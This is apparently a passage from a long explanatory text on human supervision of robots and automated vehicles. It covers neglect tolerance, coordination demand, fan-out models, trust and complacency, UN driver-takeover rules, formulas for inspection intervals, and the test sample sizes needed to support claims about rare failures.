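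If the user then has to spend 15 seconds on each robot, the pair pushes for 30 seconds and stands still for 30. A fully occupied user can keep an average of one pair (two robots) working, compared with four robots if they were independent.

Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh extended the neglect tolerance model to cover such cases. They split a robot's neglect time into free time (FT), when the user can do something unrelated, and occupied time (OT), when the user is busy with other robots in order to keep them in step with this one. Coordination demand is the occupied share:

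CD = OT / NT = 1 − FT / NT.

If a robot can be left unattended for 60 seconds, but the user spends 15 of them on its partner, CD is 0.25. A CD of 0 means the robots are independent, and a CD of 1 means the user has no free time.

The researchers tried the measure on 14 people who used two robots to push a simulated box. When participants steered the robots directly, none of them did any of a secondary matching task, and CD was 1. When they could set waypoints, they had some free time, but less if one robot was a different, less capable model, because unequal pushes kept turning the box.

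In a second experiment, 19 people searched a simulated building with six robots. Three "explorers" made the map with laser scanners, and three "inspectors" looked for victims with cameras. A victim counted only if an inspector found them in an area an explorer had already mapped. Participants found more victims when the explorers' scanners reached 20 metres than when they reached 5. When each explorer followed an inspector automatically, coordination demand for the inspectors fell sharply. Participants also found slightly more victims than when they coordinated the same short-range robots themselves, but that difference could have been due to chance.

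Coordination demand for the explorers was higher with the long-range scanners, even though the search went better, and it showed no relationship with the number of victims that people found. One participant's figures were only 0.19 for the explorers and 0.06 for the inspectors, partly because that person ignored some of the robots while attending to others. A low coordination demand can therefore mean either that the robots work together easily or that the user has given up coordinating them. The measure describes how people divide their time, so what the team achieves has to be checked separately.

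### When a new command comes too soon

Robots in a swarm depend on one another so closely that an operator's attention can do harm. The benefit of leaving a swarm alone while it settles is called neglect benevolence, and it changes the calculations for managing several groups.

Suppose a swarm takes 20 seconds to line up after each command, makes no useful progress until then, and afterwards moves at full speed for at least a minute. The user takes 15 seconds to work out and send each command, and works continuously however many swarms there are. With one swarm, the user sends a command every 15 seconds, so the swarm never finishes lining up and makes no progress. With two swarms, each gets a command every 30 seconds and makes progress for a third of the time. With four, each gets a command every minute and makes progress for two-thirds of the time.

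A user with only one swarm could get the same benefit by waiting, but has to know that waiting helps. A swarm that is still lining up may look as if it is responding incorrectly to the command, so a careful operator would want to correct it. The extra visits that helped the robots in Whetten and colleagues' simulation would make this swarm perform worse.

A second operator adds the risk that commands will arrive too often. In the bomb and mine search, either person could command any robot, and the robot followed whichever command came last. If two people shared a swarm under the same rules and each waited a sensible 30 seconds between commands, the swarm could still receive a new command every 15 seconds and never make progress.

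## Why do people step in earlier or later than a robot needs?

A rescuer who leaves a robot alone has to guess when it will need help. Suppose the robot can drive alone for 60 seconds. If the rescuer expects trouble after 35 seconds and turns back to the robot then, the help comes 25 seconds early. If the rescuer expects the robot to last two minutes, it stands still for the second minute.

*Fan-Out Revisited* therefore splits neglect time into the time a robot can work without help and the time its user estimates that it can. The older fan-out formulas use a single neglect time, which mixes the robot's ability with the user's judgement.

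### Robot ability as an upper limit

The robot in the fan-out example runs alone for 60 seconds and keeps working during its 15 seconds of instruction, so a user who estimates the 60 seconds exactly can keep five robots working. A user who always returns after 35 seconds gets only 50 seconds of work for every 15 seconds of attention, enough to keep 3.3 robots working. If a user with five robots returns to each after 90 seconds, each robot is idle for the last 30, so on average 3.6 of the five are working.

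The user who returns late could make up the loss by adding two robots. Seven robots would take up all of the user's time, and on average five would be working. Extra robots wouldn't help the user who returns early, who has no time left for them.

Either mistake can make a fan-out formula overestimate how many robots a person can keep working. If a researcher measures the robot's ability in a separate test, the formula 1 + NT / IT gives five robots for the early user, who can keep only 3.3 working. If the researcher times the late user's absences, the formula gives seven, although no more than five can be working on average. This fits the overestimates that *Fan-Out Revisited* found with both common formulas. Its own model was more accurate. The paper also found that actual fan-out fell further below the robots' potential as the gap between the human estimate and the robots' ability grew.

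A researcher has to know both times to study them separately. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes two simulated escape rooms built for this kind of research. In the simpler one, a player sends robots to collect keys and carry them to locks before time runs out. The robots travel in straight lines at a set speed, so the software can calculate how long each will stay busy. During each interaction, the player estimates how long the robot will work alone.

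The player can't watch the robots continuously afterwards. The overview shows projected paths and countdown timers, both based on the player's own estimates. If the player estimates 40 seconds for a job that takes 25, the robot stops with 15 seconds left on the timer.

The second escape room adds walls, moving traffic and longer lists of jobs. For example, players can tell a robot to search a room for a key of a certain color and take it to a door. If a player interrupts a robot, the software estimates how long the robot could have worked unattended by adding the time it had worked to the time it would have needed to finish its planned route. Perkins and colleagues note that heavy traffic could make this estimate inaccurate. They also count any activity as acceptable performance, so a robot carrying the wrong key still counts as working.

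*Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) tested the new model in a setting with more uncertainty about the surroundings, the robots' behavior and the interaction. The model again predicted fan-out more accurately than the two older ones. After calibration for measurement error, its predictions also stayed within an upper bound, which the older models lack. For example, if the user of the 60-second robot forgets about it for five minutes, 1 + NT / IT gives a fan-out of 21, because the formula counts all five minutes as time the robot can work unattended.

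In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a dissertation covering three experiments, Perkins (2025) concludes that team size depends on how well people's attention matches what the robots can do, rather than on robot autonomy alone. Doubling a robot's running time to two minutes gains nothing if its user still comes back after 35 seconds. Perkins also found that commanding robots in groups allows larger teams but makes it harder for the operator to observe and direct individual robots.

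### How experience changes the timing

People learn how long a robot can be left alone partly by watching it get out of trouble. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of robotics or AI, and five had substantial experience. The robot's movements were prerecorded, so everyone saw the same events until they stepped in.

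Each tunnel contained a planned failure, such as a narrow passage where the robot got stuck. Participants could help once per tunnel by placing a waypoint on the map. The simulation then stopped, and Jiang and colleagues later ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered with that waypoint. They compared the timing of each intervention with a baseline of ten seconds after the robot got stuck at the planned failure.

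Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped or was close to a wall. More experienced people gave the robot time to recover. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself in that time.

The robot covered significantly more ground after help from the intermediate and experienced groups than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. The novices' waypoints differed in quality as well as timing. Experienced participants pointed the robot away from trouble, while novices and intermediates often pointed it in an unhelpful direction, and in one tunnel they sent it into the narrow passage. The experiment therefore can't show how much novices would have gained by waiting longer.

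In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious difficulty until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short unexplored one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The simulation stopped at the first intervention, so anyone who had stepped in earlier never saw the mistake, though a real supervisor could have stepped in again.

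Confidence was a poor guide to whether help would be useful. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates 4.2.

The differences between groups are less certain than the significance tests suggest. The analysis appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four of them. The comparison with the robot working alone also seems to use only one run per tunnel. The study suggests that experienced supervisors wait longer and help more effectively, but it included only five of them, so the size of their advantage is very uncertain.

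Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help, and this preference didn't differ significantly with expertise. If the robot did so reliably, users wouldn't have to estimate how long it can manage alone. But it can ask only if it detects its own problem, and a robot moving steadily through the wrong tunnel may not detect one.

### Visits to a robot that needs nothing

An early return takes up time even if the user doesn't change anything. Suppose someone looking after several of the 60-second robots also makes one unnecessary five-second check on each robot in every 75-second round. Each robot now takes 20 seconds of attention per round instead of 15, so the number one person can look after falls from five to 3.75.

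In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Wijesoma, Calderon and colleagues (2010) added the demands that false alarms place on the user to the fan-out formula. In experiments with real and simulated humanoid soccer robots, fan-out estimates dropped significantly, both when people steered the robots and when the robots were partly autonomous. Extra demands on the user can only lower the estimate, so some drop was inevitable.

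Elara, Calderon and Zhou (2011) ran a better test in *Extended neglect tolerance model & human robot teams*, comparing predictions with the measured performance of a service robot in a walking-assistance task. They set the lowest acceptable performance at 80% of the robot's peak, up from 50% previously. The extended model's predictions largely agreed with the measured false-alarm demands and robot performance, and it estimated performance and attention demand better than the original model did.

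It can be hard to say which visits are unnecessary. A check that finds a robot running normally hasn't helped the robot, but it may have been the rescuer's only way to learn that the robot was fine. After ten such checks, the rescuer also has some reason to wait longer before the next one. A clear status display could save much of the time spent on checks without any change to the robot's ability.

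### Does watching a robot mean distrusting it?

Someone who distrusts a robot is likely to keep watching it after giving it a command. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* accounts for this when calculating attention demand by adding an indirect interaction time, which depends on trust, to the time spent giving instructions. Researchers can also use the time people spend watching to measure their trust. An advantage over a questionnaire is that this records what people do while the robot is working, rather than what they report afterwards.

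Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, tried this with 60 people and a Cozmo, a small toy-like robot on treads. The robot crossed three large picture maps, taking about a minute on each. Participants had to press a button if it entered a certain type of square, such as water on a map of Egypt. At the same time, they played Snake, a computer game in which the player steers a growing snake and loses by hitting a wall or the snake's own body. They couldn't pause the game, so they could lose points if they looked at the robot for too long.

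Each participant saw the robot make one early error, one late error and no error, in varying order. Rosenthal and Carter told half the participants beforehand that the robot was programmed to avoid certain squares, and only asked the other half to press a button if it entered one. They treated slower and less successful play as a sign that a participant was watching the robot more and trusting it less.

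Participants left more time between key presses around the moment of an error. They may have been watching more closely, but the task itself could also have slowed them down. They had to report the error by pressing a separate button to the left of the laptop, which they did not have to do when the robot behaved correctly.

On the first two maps, people who had heard the explanation pressed more keys and lost the game less often than people who hadn't. By the third map the difference had disappeared, apparently because everyone had become familiar with the robot. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but the differences on individual maps were not. Everyone saw the maps in the same order, so the effect of familiarity is hard to separate from the effect of the particular map.

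Rosenthal and Carter conclude that behavior revealed subtle changes in trust that questionnaires missed. Their results for the explanation fit this conclusion, since it changed how people played but had no general effect on their ratings. Their results for the robot's errors don't fit, because people rated the robot as less reliable and trusted it less when it made errors. These detailed results also contradict the paper's introduction, where they write that the surveys showed no difference in trust when the robot made errors.

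The paper also uses "neglect tolerance" to mean a supervisor's willingness to do other work, whereas Crandall and colleagues used it to describe a robot and its interface. The distinction matters because people may watch a robot closely for reasons that have little to do with distrust, such as curiosity about a new machine or a wish to learn what it can do. In this experiment, participants had also been told to report the robot's errors, so the task itself required some watching.

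They may also be cautious because a failure would be serious. Suppose a robot has a 5% chance of getting into trouble while a rescuer studies the next picture, and a two-second glance would prevent it. If trouble means 20 seconds of lost progress, the expected loss is one second, which is less than the glance takes. If trouble means falling down a stairwell and ending an hour's search, the expected loss is three minutes. The rescuer should then look, even though their estimate of the robot's reliability hasn't changed. The operator who never looked away from the Packbot in the street had the same good reason to be cautious.

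Watching time is therefore most useful as a measure of trust when everyone has the same task, stakes and level of familiarity. Even then, it helps to ask people why they looked.

### When people stop checking

Complacency is the opposite error, in which a person checks a machine less often than its reliability warrants, usually because it has worked well so far. The person comes to overestimate how long the robot can be left unattended.

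A streak of successes can mislead a robot's user. If a robot fails on one run in 100, there is a 61% chance that its user will see 50 runs without a failure. The user might reasonably conclude that failures are rare, but not that they never happen. Looking away for longer may still be sensible if a failure merely stops the robot, but 50 good runs are very weak grounds for doing so if a failure could injure somebody.

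A missed failure doesn't by itself prove complacency. Suppose a rescuer has correctly worked out that checking every 40 seconds is the best use of their time. A robot that gets stuck five seconds after a check will stand still for 35 seconds, even though the rescuer has made no mistake. To show complacency, a researcher has to compare how often the person checks with how often they should, given how likely and how serious a failure would be. Overload could explain many of the unnoticed problems in the drone experiment just as well as misplaced trust could. Attention can also fade during a long watch, whatever the person thinks of the machine.

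Explanations might make complacency more likely. Rosenthal and Carter acknowledge that telling people a robot will avoid certain squares could lead them to assume it won't make errors. Their participants still reported errors quickly and accurately, but each trial lasted only a minute and contained at most one error, which gave people little time to become complacent.

### Is independence the right goal?

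Even a machine that never fails can be difficult to work with. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) object to treating greater independence as the main route to better machines. They point out that "autonomy" can mean self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, or self-directedness, freedom from outside control. Neither describes how well a machine works with people and other machines. They want designers to make machines better at supporting interdependence.

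In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) propose an alternative that divides interdependence into "hard" and "soft". Interdependence is hard when one party can't do the job without the other, as when a robot needs somebody to open a door. It is soft when help is optional but useful, such as a warning about a step or a message about running late.

A neglect time can easily leave out the value of optional help. Suppose a robot can search a floor alone in ten minutes, but would need only six if the rescuer told it that the east wing was empty. Its neglect time is ten minutes either way, which doesn't show that a brief conversation would save four minutes.

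Johnson and colleagues ask designers to consider observability, predictability and directability. For the rescue robot, designers would ask whether the rescuer can see what the robot is doing, predict what it will do next and change its course. The same questions apply in reverse, since the robot may also need to know what the rescuer is doing.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues had already tested the objection in a simple game, described in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (2012). They paired each of 24 students with a software agent, and each pair had to fetch colored blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The partners couldn't see each other, and each could see only the blocks in the room it was in.

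The students played with four versions of the agent. The least autonomous needed a command for each basic step, such as entering a room or picking up a block. The next version combined some of these steps. A third could find or deliver a block of a given color, but the student chose which. The most autonomous could complete the entire task after one command, so in principle the student could neglect it indefinitely. Johnson and colleagues made sure that no version made mistakes in its own work, to exclude problems caused by trusting a faulty machine.

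Greater autonomy reduced the number of commands and the time the agent stood idle, but it left students less aware of what the agent was doing. With the most autonomous version, both partners sometimes carried blocks of the same color, and the agent blocked the student from entering a room far more often than with any other version. When asked which team had performed best, 63% of students chose the third version and 17% chose the most autonomous one.

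The effect on overall speed is much less clear. Average completion times were slightly longer with the most autonomous agent than with the third version, but the differences between versions weren't statistically significant. Johnson and colleagues also report that 83% of students were fastest with a version other than the most autonomous one. We would expect 75% if all four were equally good, so this is little evidence that the most autonomous agent slowed students down.

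The agent also communicated unusually little, reporting when it had finished a task but never what it had found or was carrying. Johnson and colleagues left out support for coordination to see what autonomy did without it, and they argue that many real systems are similarly opaque. A simple message such as "I have the red block" might have prevented much of the duplicated work. The experiment therefore shows that a capable partner can cause problems if it works silently on a shared task, but not that a long neglect time causes those problems by itself.

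Neglect tolerance doesn't require a designer to make independence the goal. Olsen and Goodrich aimed instead to reduce interaction effort without making the work less effective. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, cite the coactive-design critique and still see a use for measuring how much help a machine needs. They define "fulfilment" as

fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|,

where BP is the set of all courses of events that the machine's program can produce within a time limit, SP is the set of those that reach the goal, and the bars denote the size of each set. If 80 of 100 equally weighted courses reach the goal, fulfilment is 0.8.

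A thermostat that always cools its room in time has a fulfilment of 1, although it can do very little. Goodrich and colleagues also argue that machines and people can achieve more by interacting than any of them could alone, though they may get in each other's way. The critics largely agree. A machine's ability to manage alone indicates how much help it needs, but we have to look at the team's results to tell whether more help would be worthwhile.

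How much independence is useful depends on what the person is doing. A rescuer studying pictures from another building mainly needs a robot that can be left alone for a long time, while one lifting rubble with the robot needs to know what it will do next. Predictability helps in both cases, because a person who can foresee when a robot will need help is less likely to return too early or too late. Matthew Johnson, who led the work on coactive design, and Michael Goodrich, who helped develop neglect tolerance, later worked together on *Fan-Out Revisited*. Their model uses the robot's ability to work alone as the upper limit and the person's estimate of that ability to explain why teams fall short of it.

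## How long is it safe to leave a system unattended?

A supervisor who knows a robot's average neglect time exactly can still misjudge how long it is safe to leave the robot alone. Suppose a robot runs for 10 minutes on average before it fails. If failures come at random, a running robot is equally likely to fail in the next minute however long it has been going. The chance that it fails within t minutes is then

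F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10).

At 10 minutes, this chance is 63%. A supervisor who wants to be 90% sure of finding the robot still running has to return within about 63 seconds, and one who wants to be 99% sure has to return within about 6 seconds.

These shorter times are safe intervals. A safe interval is the longest unattended period that keeps the chance of failure below a stated limit. If the limit is ε and random failures take m minutes on average, the safe interval is

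t = −m ln(1 − ε).

Now take a second robot that also runs for 10 minutes on average, but fails only when its battery runs out. Its running times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one minute.

| Chance of no failure | Safe interval, random failures | Safe interval, battery failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63 seconds | 8.7 minutes |
| 99% | 6 seconds | 7.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.6 seconds | 6.9 minutes |

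The two robots have the same average, but at the 99% level a supervisor could leave the second alone 76 times as long as the first.

The first row of the table corresponds to the 90% confidence threshold that Crandall and colleagues suggested as an alternative to average performance.

A few early failures can greatly shorten the safe interval while hardly changing the average. Suppose a bad instruction makes the battery robot get stuck within the first minute in one run out of 50. The average running time falls only from 10 minutes to about 9.8, but the 99% safe interval drops from 7.7 minutes to less than one, because 2% of runs now fail in the first minute. An experimenter who timed 20 runs would have a 67% chance of seeing no such failure.

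The limit also applies only to a single absence. A supervisor who changes the battery every 7.7 minutes leaves the robot about 62 times in an eight-hour shift, and the chance of at least one failure in that shift is 46%. To keep that chance at 1%, the supervisor would have to return about every 6.4 minutes.

Returning sooner to the robot with random failures doesn't prevent them, because a visit doesn't change how likely the robot is to fail in the next minute. It only lets somebody deal with a failure sooner.

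### What happens after a failure

A 1% limit may be too strict for a robot that just stops and much too loose for one that could fall on somebody. Suppose a supervisor will accept losing an average of six seconds of work per absence. If a failure wastes one minute of work, the chance of failure can be as high as 10%, and the supervisor can leave the robot with random failures for 63 seconds. If a failure wastes ten minutes, the chance can be only 1%, and the safe interval shrinks to 6 seconds. There is no obvious way to convert an injury into minutes of work, so somebody has to choose that limit directly.

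The safe interval also depends on whether the supervisor learns of the failure. Suppose an alarm immediately reports nine out of ten failures, and the supervisor can always respond in time. Then only the silent failures matter, and they happen once every 100 minutes on average. The 99% safe interval rises from 6 seconds to one minute, although the robot fails just as often. Silent problems can dominate in practice, as they did in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment.

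A supervisor also needs time to return and understand the situation. Crandall and colleagues estimate this time by measuring how long a robot's performance takes to start improving after the user turns back to it, though they warn that the estimate may not always be accurate. A supervisor who needs 30 seconds has to turn back to the battery robot after 7.2 minutes rather than 7.7. For the other robot, no schedule of visits would let that supervisor meet the 99% limit, because the safe interval ends before they are ready to act.

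A person may need more time when something unusual happens. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Mary Cummings described a limited experiment in which supervisory control helped under normal conditions but could slow the response to a simulated accident, though it was still no worse than manual control. A designer who times supervisors during routine visits may therefore allow too little time for an emergency.

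An average return time has the same weakness as an average neglect time. Suppose supervisors usually return within 5 seconds, but one time in 50 they take 20. If a robot can wait only 10 seconds, help will arrive too late in 2% of cases. If the robot can stop safely and wait as long as necessary, a slow return only delays its work.

### Handing a car back to its driver

Rules for automated driving require the car to give its driver time to respond and to stop if the driver doesn't respond. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods at up to 130 km/h. They can operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing traffic is physically separated. While the system is on, it drives the car, and the driver may be able to use the car's displays for something else.

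When the car needs the driver, it issues a "transition demand", a visual warning with a sound, a vibration or both. It also shuts off any entertainment on its displays. It has to keep driving during the demand and make the warning stronger within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" to stop. It must normally wait at least ten seconds before starting the manoeuvre, but it may start at once after a severe failure.

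At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the strongest braking the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. If the driver never responds, the car keeps moving for about 19 seconds and 520 metres after the first takeover request. For an event known in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, the regulation requires the car to issue the request early enough to stop before it gets there. A car that holds its speed until it brakes would have to issue the request at least 520 metres before the exit.

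The ten seconds are a legal minimum and don't show how long drivers need. A driver may grab the wheel within two seconds without knowing that a lorry is overtaking. If a driver responds to the demand only by taking the wheel, the regulation requires the car to confirm that they are attentive, for example by checking that they are looking mainly at the road. This solves only part of the problem, because a driver can look at the road for a moment and still miss the lorry.

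The car also has to monitor whether the driver is able to take over. It looks for signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, and must judge the driver unavailable unless at least two kinds of sign have appeared in the last 30 seconds. It then warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before it has to issue a transition demand.

Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the car has detected enough signs that the driver is available. The car could take 30 seconds to notice, then spend 15 seconds warning the driver, 10 demanding that the driver take over and 9 braking, for a total of 64 seconds. During that time, only the car can deal with traffic, so the regulation requires it to handle every situation while the system is on, including failures and emergency braking.

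Stopping is also risky, because a stationary car in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it. The regulation permits speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder.

The law is much stricter about driver assistance, in which the car steers and brakes but the driver remains responsible. Under the United Nations rules, these systems don't completely take over the driving. The driver has to supervise the car the whole time, even if it could run for an hour without needing a correction.

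Newer rules extend the idea of a safe stop to vehicles that may have no driver. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the regulations distinguish systems that need a "fallback user", who takes over on request, from systems that don't. If a system needs a fallback user and nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe, controlled state. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the accompanying guidance, would make clear that both kinds of system must aim to stop in a safe location.

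Regulation No. 185, the version of these rules for international vehicle approval, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent out the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months. China published its own mandatory standard the same day, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Chinese standard also requires a stopping manoeuvre if a fallback user fails to take over, and it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

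### How often should a supervisor look?

If a machine can't reliably signal that it needs help, its supervisor has to decide when to check it. Researchers studied this problem in people who monitored instruments long before anyone sold automated cars. In the 1960s, the psychologist John Senders treated each glance at a dial as a sample of a changing signal. Under a theorem from communication engineering, about 2W evenly spaced samples per second are enough to reconstruct a signal that contains no frequencies above W cycles per second.

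By this rule, an operator should look every five seconds at a dial whose fastest movements have a frequency of 0.1 cycles per second, and once a second at a dial that reaches 0.5 cycles per second. If each look takes half a second, the slower dial takes up 10% of the operator's attention and the faster one 50%. The operator could watch both, but adding a second fast dial would bring the total to 110%.

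Experiments broadly supported the theory's predictions of how often people look at each instrument. An extended version of the theory also accounted for what the operator had seen on the last look, since a needle close to its danger mark needs to be checked again sooner than one in the middle of the dial.

The sampling rule works for needles because there is a limit to how fast they can move between looks. That limit doesn't apply to a robot that drives normally and then drops off a kerb. The rule also treats all dials with the same W alike, even if one shows cabin temperature and another shows whether an engine is about to fail.

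*On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for choosing how long a supervisor should wait between samples to get the highest payoff, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls after each sample using the best information available. The procedure uses preposterior analysis, a statistical method for working out what a piece of information is worth before obtaining it.

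Suppose a gardener sets a greenhouse heater according to the outside temperature. The setting is right just after a reading but becomes less suitable as the weather changes. Before the next reading, the gardener can't know whether the temperature has risen or fallen, but can estimate how far it has probably moved, and therefore how much correcting the setting would help on average. Another reading is worthwhile once this benefit exceeds the effort of taking it. A reading has no value if it couldn't change the setting, for example because the heater is already at full power and the day is getting colder.

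People don't necessarily check a system on the best schedule. *Supervisory sampling and control* describes an experiment in which participants chose when to sample a randomly changing signal and tried to match it with a control. They were penalized for each sample and for the squared difference between the signal and their setting. They fell short of the best strategy in several consistent ways. An optimal schedule is therefore useful as a guide for supervisors but predicts their behavior poorly.

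### Calculating an inspection interval

For a machine that either works or has failed, a short calculation gives the best time between checks. Let c be the cost of one check, λ the average number of failures per minute, L the loss for each minute that a failure goes unnoticed, and T the number of minutes between checks.

Checking costs c/T per minute. As long as failures are rare, the chance of one between two checks is about λT, and it then goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average. The expected loss is therefore λT × L × T/2 per interval, or λLT/2 per minute. Adding the two costs gives

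cost per minute = c/T + λLT/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first part and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

T = √(2c / (λL)).

Suppose a check costs $1, the machine fails once every 600 minutes on average, and an unnoticed failure loses $3 a minute. Then c = 1, λ = 1/600 and L = 3, so

T = √(2 × 1 / (3/600)) = √400 = 20 minutes.

At this interval, checks cost 5 cents a minute and failures cost another 5 cents. Checking every 10 minutes or every 40 minutes instead raises the total from 10 cents a minute to 12.5, so a moderate error in the interval does little harm. Errors in the other figures also have a reduced effect on the best interval because the formula takes a square root. If the machine fails four times as often as expected, the best interval only halves.

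The same formula works for a process that drifts at random, like the gardener's weather. If the expected squared error grows by s per minute after each reading, s replaces λL.

The cheapest interval may not be safe. With checks every 20 minutes, the chance of a failure between two checks is 3.3%. A 1% limit would require a check every six minutes and raise the average cost to about 18 cents a minute. If L already includes every kind of harm, the extra checks waste money. If the limit exists because a failure could injure somebody and L counts only lost production, the six-minute interval should take priority.

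### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula assumes a constant risk of failure. For the battery robot, which fails every 10 minutes on average, it gives an interval of 2.6 minutes with the same check cost and loss, but this robot almost never fails that early. If every visit includes a fresh battery at no extra cost, the best interval is about 8.3 minutes, and checking every 2.6 minutes would cost three times as much.

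For other machines, the risk is highest at the start. A robot with a misplaced waypoint may go wrong in its first few seconds, so its supervisor should check the robot soon after giving the instruction and can then wait longer. The best schedule for such a machine has unequal gaps between checks, which a single value of T can't describe.

The formula also assumes that the loss grows at a constant rate until somebody notices. With a fire or a leak, each minute may do more damage than the last. Suppose a failure costs $0.30 times the square of the number of minutes it goes unnoticed. After 10 minutes it has cost $30, the same as before, but after 20 it has cost $120 instead of $60. The best interval falls from 20 minutes to about 14.

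Some harm happens all at once. If a robot falls down a stairwell, the damage is the same whether the supervisor arrives ten seconds or an hour later. Checking more often whether it has fallen would take more of the supervisor's time without reducing the damage. To prevent the fall, the supervisor has to notice that the robot is approaching the stairs, or the designer has to keep it away from them.

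Failures that give some warning fall between these cases. Suppose a survey boat starts to leak and will sink in five minutes unless its operator spends one minute saving it. An operator who checks every four minutes will always be in time, but one who checks every 20 minutes will save the boat in one case out of five. The time between the first sign and the harm determines the longest acceptable interval, even if boats rarely leak.

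Finally, the formula assumes that a check always finds the fault. If each check has an independent chance q of finding it, the average unnoticed time rises from T/2 to T(1/q − 1/2), and the best interval becomes

T = √(c / (λL(1/q − 1/2))).

With q at 0.5 and the other figures unchanged, the interval drops from 20 minutes to 11.5, and the minimum cost rises by 73%. Real checks are seldom independent. If a robot's display shows the wrong position, a rescuer who misses the error on one visit will probably miss it on the next. If the display doesn't show the fault at all, checking it more often won't help.

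### How many trials does a claim about rare failures need?

All these calculations need a failure rate, and rare failures are hard to measure. Suppose a robot has a chance p of failing during each absence. The chance that it gets through n independent absences without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below a chosen limit, a tester needs enough failure-free runs to make such a streak no more than 5% likely for a robot at that limit. This requires

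n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p,

with p set to the limit.

| Limit on the chance of failure | Failure-free runs needed | Testing time for 10-minute absences |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours |

A single failure raises the number of runs needed for the 1% limit from 299 to about 470. Experiments on neglect tolerance have rarely included nearly that many runs, because they were meant to estimate averages. Even if none of Crandall's 27 samples for the point-to-point robot at a complexity of 0.35 had contained a failure, they would not quite have supported a 10% limit.

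A robot that meets the 1% limit can still fail such a test. If its chance of failure is 0.5% per run, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. A manufacturer that wants to pass on the first attempt needs either a much better robot or a longer test that allows some failures.

Testers can save time by staging dangerous situations. Suppose a warehouse robot meets a spilled liquid once every 1,000 hours and skids on it one time in 100. It skids once every 100,000 hours on average, and confirming that rate in ordinary use would take about 300,000 hours without a skid. A tester who pours out the liquid needs only 299 runs without a skid, provided the spills are realistic and the estimate of how often they occur is right. But staged tests cover only the dangers somebody has thought of, so they can't replace records from normal use.

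Those records have to include how much the machine was used, because ten crashes in a million miles are much worse than ten in 100 million. Consumer Reports (2026) argued in its comments to the US road safety regulator on the new United Nations rules that crash counts alone can't support an informed judgement of an automated system's safety. It asked for the number of miles driven with the system on, and for reports to state whether the car had asked a person to intervene, begun a safe stop or used remote help.

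Requests for help are much more common than serious crashes, so they can reveal a change in a system sooner. But they are harder to interpret, because a rise in requests could mean that the car is getting into more trouble or that its designers have made it more cautious. Regulators may also get more information about near misses, because the UK's *UN R157* proposal (2026) would require manufacturers of automated lane-keeping systems to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle.

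The standard of comparison also needs a definition. The new rules require an automated system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and Consumer Reports wants the regulator to clarify how to measure that. If the standard were one serious failure per 10 million miles, a company's cars would have to drive about 30 million miles without a serious failure to show with 95% confidence that they met it.

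Software updates make even that evidence hard to use. If a company takes three years to collect the 30 million miles and releases a new version every month, the latest version will have driven less than a million of them. The earlier miles are still useful evidence if the changes between versions were small, but the company has to show that they were.

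## When can a monitoring task be delegated to a machine?

Suppose a night guard at a solar farm has to watch a kilometre of fence. The guard could delegate the job of detecting intruders to a drone with a camera and software that recognises people. If the site later buys five drones, the guard could also delegate the job of watching the drones to software that calls when one of them needs help. Each delegation needs its own evidence, because software that reliably reports a flat battery may not detect that a drone has missed an intruder.

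Software can take over monitoring robots fairly easily when the problem is easy to detect. Goodrich and colleagues had 16 people guide a simulated robot, which sometimes got stuck, through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. People were significantly slower to deal with a stopped robot when it followed waypoints and gave no warning than when they steered it themselves. An alarm with a flashing icon removed the difference. A computer can tell from a robot's position that it has stopped, but it can't detect a missed intruder that way.

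### Misses that nobody notices

An operator can't tell a drone that has missed an intruder from one that has nothing to report. In the maze experiments, failure showed up as lost progress, so an experimenter could time it. But a patrol drone with mud on its lens could circle the fence all night without detecting anyone. If performance were measured by distance patrolled, the drone's neglect time would be as long as its battery lasted.

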